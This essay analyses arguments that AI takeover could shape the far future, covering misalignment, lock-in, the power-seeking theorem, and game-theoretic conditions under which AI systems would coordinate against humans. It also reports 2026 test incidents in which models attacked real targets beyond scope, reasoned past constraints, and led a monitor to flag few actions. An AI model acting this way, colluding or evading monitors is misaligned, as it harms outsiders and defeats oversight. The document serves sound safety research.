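# Why AI systems defeating humans could matter for billions of years

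## The claim and the steps it depends on

In June 2022 Holden Karnofsky published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a blog post arguing that if future AI systems tried to overpower humanity, they could succeed, even with abilities no better than a skilled human's. Towards the end he explains why he works on this possibility. He considers mass unemployment, misinformation and other social ills from AI real concerns, but writes that if they were the biggest ones he would probably still be helping people in low-income countries. Part of his reason is that forecasting is hard, and people can easily spend a lot of effort preparing for a challenge that never comes. He also thinks civilisation is robust, since it went through world wars and enormous changes in technology and values over the past century or so without seeming to come close to collapse. A speculative worry about a future technology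 is therefore worth his time only if it is one of "the ones that could matter for billions of years". He says AI is such a worry if there is a real possibility that AI systems will have values different from human ones and will cooperate to defeat humans.

Karnofsky came to the subject from charity. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help the global poor, and then Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). According to the Berkman Klein Center's short biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, Open Philanthropy has been among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he advises the company on how to prepare for risks from advanced AI. Much of that work is on its Responsible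 Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on managing those risks. His wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake, and he told the interviewer that he was not a neutral party. He wrote the 2022 post before he joined Anthropic but after the company was founded in 2021.

Karnofsky's post supports only part of its claim about billions of years. By "defeat" he means that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which excludes subtler harms such as manipulation. He asks readers to suppose that humans, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and then asks who would win. His answer rests mostly on how many copies of such a system its developer could run. He leaves AI systems' reasons for fighting to later posts. He also says almost nothing about why their victory would still matter in a billion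 years, so a reader can accept his whole argument about the fight and still reject the claim about its importance.

### Six steps

The claim holds only if all six steps in the table are true. The table gives each step a made-up probability, only to show the arithmetic. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps are true.

| Step | Made-up chance, given the steps before it | Running product |
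| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AI systems have values that differ from human values, by enough to matter | 50% | 50% |
| 2. They act together against humans | 40% | 20% |
| 3. They are able to defeat humans, and do | 50% | 10% |
| 4. The result lasts as long as civilisation does | 50% | 5% |
| 5. Civilisation goes on for a very long time and grows very large | 60% | 3% |
| 6. That future is worse than the one it replaces | 80% | 2.4% |

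None of these probabilities is below 40%, but multiplied together they give about one in forty. On these figures, the chance of defeat is 10%, and defeat would be a catastrophe for everyone alive whatever came later. For it to matter for billions of years, the last three steps must also hold, which reduces the probability by three quarters.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, used the same method on a closely related argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked whether (1) by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand the value of power; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; (4) some of the unsafe ones will seek power over humans; (5) this will end in the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone;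 and (6) that would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He multiplied his six probabilities and got about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Most of his premises deal with how dangerous systems come to exist. Permanence is only one word in his fifth premise, and the comparison with other futures is part of his sixth. Karnofsky's claim depends mainly on those two points, so this report treats each as a separate step.

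Multiplying like this can mislead, and Carlsmith attaches cautions to his own figures. The most common mistake is to forget that the probabilities are conditional. Suppose AI systems would act together against humans only if their values differed from human ones, and the overall chance that they would do so is 20%. Someone who multiplies this 20% by the 50% for differing values gets 10%, which counts the doubt about values twice. The right figure for the second step is 40%, the chance of joint action once the values do differ, which gives a product of 20%. The result also depends on the number of steps. Someone who cautiously assigns 80% to every step will get 26% with six steps and 11% with ten, even if the ten describe the same events in finer detail. And the product covers only one route to a bad outcome, so it is at most a lower bound on the chance that AI goes badly. 80,000 Hours put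 Karnofsky's own 2025 odds of things going well at roughly 50/50, even if humanity stays reckless. Those odds cover every route at once, so they are weak evidence about this chain in particular.

The six steps also call for different kinds of evidence. Whether AI systems act together, whether they can win and whether the result lasts are questions of fact, though nobody can wait long enough to check the last one. Whether the resulting future is worse is mainly a question of value, and two people could agree on every forecast in the table and still disagree about it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), a philosopher who doubts the argument for AI takeover, lists several grounds for denying that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. They include the view that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better,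 the possibility that our descendants would suffer, and the possibility that whatever replaced us would be wiser and more numerous. He does not argue for any of them, but each, if correct, would block the final step even if all the other steps held.

The remaining two steps each involve questions of both fact and value. How long civilisation will last and how far it will spread are questions for physics and forecasting, but whether a future with a trillion times more people matters a trillion times more is a moral question. Similarly, researchers can study what an AI system aims at, but they need some standard to judge which departures from human values are serious.

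### AGI, misalignment and lock-in

Most writing on the subject assumes artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) defines this as AI that can do every task at least as well, and as cheaply, as any given human. The paper deliberately assumes only this roughly human level of ability, not superintelligence. Karnofsky's post assumes a slightly less capable system, which has no body but can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Carlsmith assumes even less, because his systems only have to beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. AI systems might therefore be able to defeat humans before full AGI arrives, but the arguments that the result would last depend more heavily on AGI.

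Misaligned AI is AI whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers, or humans in general, want. Thorstad compares several versions of this definition and points out that all of them are very easy to satisfy. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would fear it. He says the argument needs a much stronger meaning and offers two possibilities. An AI system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or it might weigh that harm properly but care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. Karnofsky uses the term in a strong sense, to describe AI that disempowers humans entirely and produces a future with little connection to anything humans value. Evidence that an AI system meets the weak definition does not show that it is misaligned in this strong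 sense.

The long-term trajectory of civilisation is the course it takes over millions of years or more, including who shapes it and by what values. Most events, even terrible ones, probably have no predictable effect on it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out three conditions for an event to have such an effect. The effect must be one that could easily have failed to happen, it must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it must change how good we should expect the far future to be. The usual objection is that, over thousands of years, later events outweigh the effects of whatever people did earlier.

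*AGI and Lock-in* defines an important feature of the future as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define this uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows how they tend to go, but still cannot predict the weather. In global value lock-in, the feature is the values of powerful actors. Many different values might have won out among them beforehand, but afterwards they all hold values from a much narrower set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. A lock-in need not be permanent, and one that ended after a billion years, when an alien civilisation arrived, would still count.

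They contrast this with a definition from Ord's *The precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, where lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change". The two definitions disagree about cases where those in power could change course but never will. Suppose a group of AI systems controls every army and factory on Earth and has settled on a goal it could abandon at any time but sees no reason to, and never will. On a plain reading of Ord's definition, nothing is locked in, because the group could still change the future. On the other definition, the future became locked in when the group won, because a well-informed observer could from then on predict its values. Forethought's essay treats rulers who could change course but won't as one of the central cases of lock-in, and prefers the definition by Finnveden and colleagues for that reason.

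That definition has weaknesses, some of which its inventors admit. It does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled views of people who have thought for a long time and remain open to argument. It is also vague, because nothing fixes how much uncertainty is "notable". It is still the better definition for judging Karnofsky's claim, because the claim is about what will happen after a defeat, not what somebody could do in theory.

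In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky concedes that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He says that even without lock-in, this century would still be the last chance to shape the handover from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. That seems right, and it would be reason enough for concern. But if billions of years of unpredictable events followed the handover, nobody today could say which way it would change the far future, and the particular claim about billions of years would fail.

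### Extinction, dictatorship and harm that people can repair

People often describe AI takeover as an extinction risk, but it differs from a risk like an asteroid strike in what would probably follow. If an asteroid sterilised the Earth, there would be no civilisation afterwards, so anyone who prefers a future with civilisation to an empty one has a reason to prevent it. AI systems that defeated humans would probably build a civilisation of their own. In that case, preferring civilisation to emptiness isn't a reason to prevent the takeover, and one has to judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one, as Forethought's essay points out.

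MacAskill makes the same point more bluntly in a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). (Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are a leading reason for choosing some actions now over others.) He writes that AI safety is about who guides the future, not whether there is one. He thinks there is a less than 1% chance that some event before 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that some event will meaningfully affect the long-run value of civilisation. He also expects humans to survive perhaps 80% or more of takeovers, because keeping some alive would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources and only a few AI systems would need to care slightly. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, replied that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the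 most likely result. This disagreement matters a great deal to the humans involved but less to the claim about billions of years, since AI systems decide what happens next in both versions.

A human dictatorship built on AI is much closer to Karnofsky's worry. A head of state, or someone inside an AI company who has made its models secretly loyal to them, could use AI systems to take over the world and keep control of it. The result could last as long as an AI takeover and affect as large a future. But it would depend on AI systems obeying the dictator, whereas an AI takeover depends on them disobeying people, so better methods for making AI obedient would lower the risk of an AI takeover and might well raise the risk of a human one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky guessed that a human takeover was less likely than an AI takeover, though maybe not by much, and probably at least as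 bad, since humans seem more prone to vindictiveness and to wanting others to suffer. Hutchinson reports that longtermists have moved towards this concern in recent years, but is unsure how far the arguments justify the move. Forethought's essay raises a challenge for anyone who finds it obvious that a future under AI control would be worse: if we can judge that, it is hard to see why we could not also judge whether American or Chinese dominance this century would lead to a better far future.

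The harms that Karnofsky set aside in 2022, such as unemployment and misinformation, also differ in that they could do enormous damage and still leave people able to respond. When air pollution rose in the twentieth century, people noticed, disliked it and passed laws, and it fell. He uses this example in the interview to explain why he would let most technologies go ahead and deal with problems as they appear. Ord divides existential catastrophes, from which humanity cannot recover, into extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and unrecoverable dystopia. Humanity might or might not be able to recover from a defeat by AI. If AI systems enslaved humanity but their rule broke down after two centuries, leaving humans free to rebuild, it would be among the worst things ever to happen, but it might make no difference a million years later.

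## How AI values could come to differ from human values

Developers train an AI system on many tasks, reward the attempts that score well, and adjust the system to do more of the same. They do not write values into it, and its aims are a by-product of this training. A system can have an "aim" in this sense without feeling or wishing anything. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022), the follow-up to his post on defeat, Karnofsky gives the example of the chess program Deep Blue, which aimed at checkmate in that it chose the moves that best fit plans ending in checkmate.

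### How training produces unintended aims

Training can go wrong when the reward measures a stand-in for what people want. Nobody can write human wishes down as a formula, so developers reward something they can measure. Thorstad describes a simulated gardener that was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

Milder versions appear in the training of current models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines why several Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. As part of this work, an automatic classifier searched the models' training records for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way round it and then broke it. The classifier flagged roughly 2% to 3% of training episodes for Mythos 5, one of the models involved. In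 about 42% of those, the model's excuse was that the tests would not check for the violation.

Even with a perfect reward, a system could still learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In another of Thorstad's examples, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. In a setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Watching the agent in training would not have revealed the problem, because it needed to collect keys to open the chests.

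Anthropic suspects something similar in its own models. Many of its training tasks use mock websites, where a model is right to conclude that it is in a simulation. This may have biased the models towards the same conclusion whenever they are unsure, including on the real internet. Anthropic found no single root cause for the behaviour, so this is only a hypothesis.

Human error can also make training reward the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Karnofsky imagines asking an AI system a question on which he holds a mistaken view. He marks the system down when it answers correctly and rewards it when it tells him what he already believed. If the judge is wrong about 20 of 1,000 questions, a system that answers honestly earns 980 good marks, while one that gives the answers the judge will think are correct earns 1,000, so training favours the second. The judge can't see this happening, because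 the two systems differ only on the questions he has wrong. Karnofsky assumes for simplicity that developers take no specific countermeasures. The leading companies now do, so his example shows what training tends to favour without predicting how a carefully trained system will turn out.

Finally, a system that behaves well at first may change later, even within a single long task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a hacking exercise run by the researchers' employer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The further Mythos 5 got into the exercise, the more often it answered that a real person it was targeting was simulated, though the evidence did not support this.

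It can also happen from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it hit a legitimate obstacle. The version without those exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, they will make more of these choices themselves, and a system with slightly wrong standards could pass them on or make them worse. (Whether AI systems' values would go on drifting after a takeover is a separate question.)

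### How large the difference would have to be

Nobody fears the gardener or the key collector, though both are misaligned. Most writers use an argument called instrumental convergence to explain how faults like theirs could lead to a fight over who runs the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a standard statement of it in 2012. Things such as survival, resources and power raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Karnofsky applies this to AI, arguing that a system with any unintended aim will do better if nobody can switch it off, and better still if it controls the world. He therefore expects disaster by default from any system that is powerful enough to defeat humans and aims for a state of the world they did not intend. On this view, even quite a small difference in values could lead to disaster.

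Thorstad replies that Bostrom's statement combines claims that need separate support. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. The argument for AI takeover needs a much stronger claim, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. This is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things to an extent that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

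An agent can find something useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to keep receiving a salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. Similarly, his hypothetical AI system that slightly overvalues green tea might gain from having more influence but still judge that this gain came nowhere near justifying the overthrow of humanity.

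Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an AI system values each finished mathematical proof at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at −1,000. If seizing power would let it finish 300 more proofs, it will leave humans in charge. Either of Thorstad's two strong kinds of misalignment would reverse that choice. Under *catastrophic underweighting*, the system might value disempowerment at only −100. Under *rapid swamping*, it would still value disempowerment at −1,000, but seizing power could let it finish 10,000 more proofs.

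The swamping case gives more reason to worry about small differences in values. The system has the same values whether taking over would get it 300 proofs or 10,000. A system could therefore be harmless for years and become dangerous as its abilities grow, without any change in what it wants. This would not happen if each extra proof added less value than the last and their total value could never exceed 1,000. So it matters a great deal whether a system's aims can be satisfied, perhaps more than how closely they resemble human ones.

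### The power-seeking theorem

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which most later theorems build. Their model consists of a finite set of states. An agent moves between states, each state *s* gives it a reward *R(s)*, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. Let *V\*(s, γ)* be the total discounted reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted optimally. The power of a state is then

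Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the reward functions the agent might turn out to have. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to get whatever one might happen to want.

Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, for most reward functions. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a move that keeps more options open tends to be optimal. "Most" here means most of the ways to shuffle a set of rewards among the states. Suppose a patient agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle permanently in room A or room B. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 3, 2 and 1 among these three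 outcomes. Switching off gets the highest reward in two of them, and staying on is better in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, switching off would be best in only one shuffle in a hundred. From results like these, Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem does not show that an AI system would try to disempower humanity. If a system were already trying, its resistance to being switched off would help explain why humans could not stop it. The claim about accumulating resources is only a conjecture, and power in the technical sense would be just as useful to a system that wanted to benefit people. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce a system's options, for example by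 leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

He then changes the model by replacing the single "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. The agent does nothing there except harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. So either the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and would not care how many there were. In the second case, we can infer little about whether an agent would avoid "off" from the fact that it is a single state.

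Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards doesn't help predict what the agent will do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder are added, far more shuffles favour some crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. His upbringing and capacity to learn made his actual values far more likely than the shuffled ones, and he thinks something similar would be true of a well-trained AI system.

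This last objection seems right, and it is the most damaging of the three. Training does not pick reward functions at random, so the number of possible reward functions is weak evidence of which values a trained system will have. Although Dreamland is a weak safety proposal, it shows that this number depends on how the modeller chooses to divide up the world.

Thorstad objects to the claim that a *wide range* of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic power, but this doesn't mean that power-seeking is unlikely. Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek such power, and those might be a small minority. Thorstad also accepts that the argument could succeed with more specific assumptions about how AI systems work and how people train them.

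### Whether safe AI needs human-like values

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on such assumptions in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current methods give AI systems various strange drives that happen to produce high scores in training. They think at least one of these drives will probably be open-ended, meaning that more matter and energy would always satisfy it a little better. A powerful enough system would then have a reason to take all the matter and energy it could.

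Carlsmith examines this argument in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he wrote shortly before starting a job at Anthropic. He finds it quite plausible that AI systems have strange motives, but doubts that this dooms us. In his account, whether a system tries to seize power depends on four things:

- satisfaction, or how good its best option is if it leaves humans in charge;
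- ambition, or how much it wants what power would bring;
- inhibition, or how averse it is to the methods it would have to use;
- failure aversion, or how much it wants to avoid the costs of a failed attempt.

One open-ended drive gives an AI system some ambition, but that ambition does not necessarily outweigh everything else. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it would by assuming the system could take over with almost no effort or risk.

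The stronger an AI system's position, the less its values would need to differ from human values for it to try to take over. If it could take over easily and by many routes, slight ambition would be enough, because it would risk little by trying and could avoid any method it was averse to. A system with few options, all of them risky, would need much stronger ambition or much weaker scruples.

Carlsmith also rejects the idea that an AI system's values must be exactly right. He grants, for the sake of argument, that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme would leave a nearly worthless future, a claim known as value fragility. But he says that nobody needs to build a system fit to pursue goals that way, and that the aim should be a system that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to go rogue.

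Such a system would evaluate actions as well as outcomes. For example, an agent with a rule against lying won't lie today even to prevent itself from telling five lies tomorrow. The concepts behind the rule could be quite unlike human ones, as long as the rule holds in the dangerous situations the system actually encounters. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

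He points out that, on the classic argument, even an AI system with perfect long-term goals would take over, because power would help it do good. If so, a system seeks power because of its long-range ambition, not because its values differ from human values. Karnofsky's claim needs both, since the difference in values determines how bad the result is.

AI systems might become ambitious by accident, but Carlsmith takes more seriously the possibility that companies will make them ambitious on purpose, because they want systems that can pursue results in the world over several years. He sees no strong commercial reason to build a system that cares about every galaxy for the rest of time. Still, instructions to make money and obey the law can conflict, and the harder a system pursues money, the more reason it has to get around its limits. If it will not lie, it may find an equally harmful method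 that doesn't quite count as lying, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. Carlsmith thinks a system's refusals might hold, but writes that relying on them in smarter-than-human systems with alien drives "seems extremely dangerous".

Thorstad's argument is stronger than those that derive the danger from intelligence alone or from a count of possible goals. It is weaker when applied to the systems that companies have reason to build. The theorem doesn't establish that AI systems would be ambitious, but commercial demand could lead companies to build in some ambition, and as systems become more capable, a modest amount could be enough to make them dangerous.

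### What happened in 2026

Another reason Thorstad doubts that training will produce extreme misalignment is that language models understand morality rather well. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he admits is far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Carlsmith agrees that early exposure to human concepts such as honesty makes those concepts more likely to shape a system's motives, but he notes that a system can know what a concept means without being motivated by it.

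Tests in July 2026 showed a gap of this kind. UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project. This caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

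The model had written that the project's maintainer was simulated, so its attack may have been an honest mistake. To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulator and added information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where, if asked, they would say that attacking would harm real people.

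A model's answer to a moral question in a short conversation is poor evidence of what it will do many hours into a difficult task, which weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding.

Järviniemi and colleagues also compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning about whether the maintainer was real, and every kind supported the answer that let the model continue. Mythos 5 gave such reasons more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain these mistakes. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say that is difficult to establish.

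Anthropic reached similar conclusions about four other incidents in its September inquiry. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had said the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. By September, it had decided that it had taken the models' written reasoning too much at face value, and that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Mythos 5 kept going until the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, and it became much less likely to attack when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it.

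OpenAI found a related problem in a model it had planned to release. In September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been expected in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). A newer model can evidently be less well aligned than its predecessor, but these results do not show what GPT-6.1 Astra was aiming at.

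The incidents go well beyond the green tea example. The Claude models gave too little weight to harming outsiders when avoiding that harm would have kept them from finishing a task. This looks like Thorstad's catastrophic underweighting on a very small scale, with a software project or a company at stake rather than all of humanity. When Mythos 5 held back from an attack in AISI's wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, its stated reason was usually a practical obstacle rather than the harm the attack would do.

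The evidence for ambition is much weaker. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between AI systems and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. A system whose only goal is to finish an exercise has no use for power after it ends. The testers had also asked the models to attack something and had switched off the models' safeguards, and Järviniemi and colleagues say their results may not carry over to other kinds of work. Someone can accept everything in these reports and still think takeover is unlikely. At most, the reports warn of what might happen if a system with the same disregard for harm were given a much larger and longer task.

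Newer models offer some reassurance, though it is hard to say how much. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. The improvement could therefore come from better values or from a better ability to recognise tests.

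Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment of this severity in its models. The company had allowed that it might misjudge a model's values. In *Claude's new constitution*, a January 2026 statement of the principles it uses to train its general-access models, Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other aims, including ethics, when they conflict. Its stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

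This makes sense even if the values are probably good. A model with good values usually loses little by accepting correction, whereas one with bad values could do great damage by resisting it, and for now nobody can reliably tell which kind a given model is. Like Carlsmith's proposal, the policy requires only a limited disposition to accept human control, not perfect values. But Anthropic has to instil that disposition with the same imperfect methods that produce the other faults, and a model can get past its overseers without trying to. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed.

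## Why AI systems might act together against humans

The balance-of-power objection to AI takeover scenarios is that even an AI system intent on gaining power would have to contend with other AI systems. Many companies and governments will run AI systems, and if one developer's systems attacked humans, the rest could help humans fight back. For example, if ten developers each ran a tenth of the world's AI systems, one developer's systems that turned on humans would face all of humanity's resources plus nine tenths of all AI systems.

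In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky finds the objection a reasonable reply to many horror stories about AI, but thinks it doesn't hold if AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate. The outcome then depends on how the number and resources of all AI systems compare with those of all humans. In the example, having ten developers instead of one doesn't protect anyone if all ten developers' systems turn against humans.

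The reply is sound but incomplete. It depends on whether AI systems would side with each other, which Karnofsky says little about. In a footnote, he admits that he gives no detail on how they might coordinate, and suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Sending messages would be easier than forming an alliance, because each system would also need a reason to join and grounds for expecting that enough others would.

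If one developer's systems attacked while everyone else's carried on with their ordinary work, humans would have to fight the attackers without AI help. The balance-of-power objection depends on AI systems actively defending people, or at least warning them, so it could fail even without a large conspiracy.

### When joining would pay

Suppose an AI system would like a takeover to succeed, and values success at 1. A failed attempt costs it 4, because humans would then shut it down or retrain it, and staying out is worth 0. (All these numbers are made up.) If the chance of success is *p*, the expected value of joining is

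*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

which is above zero only if *p* is above 80%.

Suppose also that the attempt works only if nine other systems join, and that each of them is 90% likely to. If they decide independently, the chance that all nine join is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The system should therefore stay out, even though it wants the takeover and thinks each of the others will probably join. For joining to pay, it would have to be about 97.6% sure of each of them. If the nine are copies of one model that always decide alike, either all of them join or none do, and the chance that all nine join is about 90%. (A system that was itself a copy, and knew the others would do whatever it did, could be surer still.)

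| Situation | Chance of success | Value of joining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine others decide independently, and all must join | 39% | −2.1 |
| Nine copies decide alike, and all must join | 90% | 0.5 |
| Nine others decide independently, but any seven are enough | 95% | 0.7 |
| Nine others decide independently and all must join, but failure costs only 0.5 | 39% | 0.1 |

AI systems that are not copies of each other can also revolt together. They have just as good a reason to join as copies do if the plan can succeed even when a couple of systems refuse. They may also join a revolt that is unlikely to succeed if they have little to lose, for example because they expect humans to replace them soon anyway.

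The game can also end peacefully, because even systems that would all like a takeover won't join one if each expects the others to stay out. But a small change in expectations could end that peace, since a system that behaves perfectly at 79% will rebel at 81%. Karnofsky makes a similar point about civil wars, in which people mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to band together and win. He expects scattered incidents of AI misbehaviour before a coordinated attempt, but on this view a long quiet period would be weak evidence of safety.

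### Reasons to expect coordination

A company can run thousands or millions of copies of one model, and copies with the same information tend to reach the same conclusion. They might be able to act together without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do from what it would do itself.

Deciding the same way hurts a group, though, when its members need to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose one of two services or waited. A group could finish eight jobs only if at least six agents asked for one service and at least two asked for the other. Groups whose agents all had the same information left capacity unused. In two of the models, groups did much better when each agent also received its own number than when all nine received the same number, even though the agents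 chose each service about as often in both cases.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) describes a similar problem in the Minority Game, where players pick one of two options and those on the less popular side win. In a pilot with 11 agents, a single copy of a stronger model had a slight edge over copies of a weaker one. The edge vanished with two or three copies of the stronger model, and six copies did worse than the five weaker agents. The pilot used one pair of models and at most three runs of each set-up, so it proves little. Still, a takeover would require dividing up the work, and copies that merely thought alike would have to find a way to do that.

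Models from different companies are less alike than copies of the same model, but they are trained on much of the same text with similar methods, so they may share some faults. They could also have a common interest in escaping human control, even if their goals are unrelated. For example, one system's only goal might be to produce mathematical proofs, and another's might be to produce green tea. If humans stay in charge, they may switch both systems off, and neither would achieve its goal. If the two systems remove humans and toss a coin for control of the world, each has a 50% chance of achieving its goal completely, so both gain from the alliance.

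In that example, the system that loves proofs could just as well make a deal with humans against the one that loves tea. Which alliance forms would depend on what each side could offer and whose promises the others could believe.

AI systems may be better than humans at making believable promises. Humans can't inspect each other's minds, but one AI system could let another examine its software or test copies of it in thousands of simulated situations. Two systems could also build a third to enforce their bargain. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, has published one in which rival AI systems make such a deal. An AI called Consensus-1 enforces their treaty, which leaves the Earth to humans and gives the stars to the misaligned systems.

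A reader of the scenario pointed out a difficulty with the deal. The misaligned systems have to convince another AI system, Elara, that they are as powerful as they claim while trying to hide the weapons they have been making. The reader also wondered why other countries would sign a treaty without knowing how anyone would enforce it.

Developers can't yet reliably tell a model's goals by examining its software. AI systems would have to be much better at this before they could trust each other on that basis. If humans also had tools that good, they could check an AI system's promises and bargain with it themselves.

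### Reasons to doubt it

Allies with different goals have to worry about what happens after they win. A weaker AI system might expect a stronger one to turn on it once humans were out of the way, and so prefer a world where humans still held some power. AI systems that all wanted freedom could also still disagree about how to divide what they gained.

Loyalty to users would also make a conspiracy harder. Developers train AI systems to serve their users, and even partly successful training would have this effect. A system that mostly does what its user wants has no obvious reason to help a stranger's AI seize power, and some reason to stop it.

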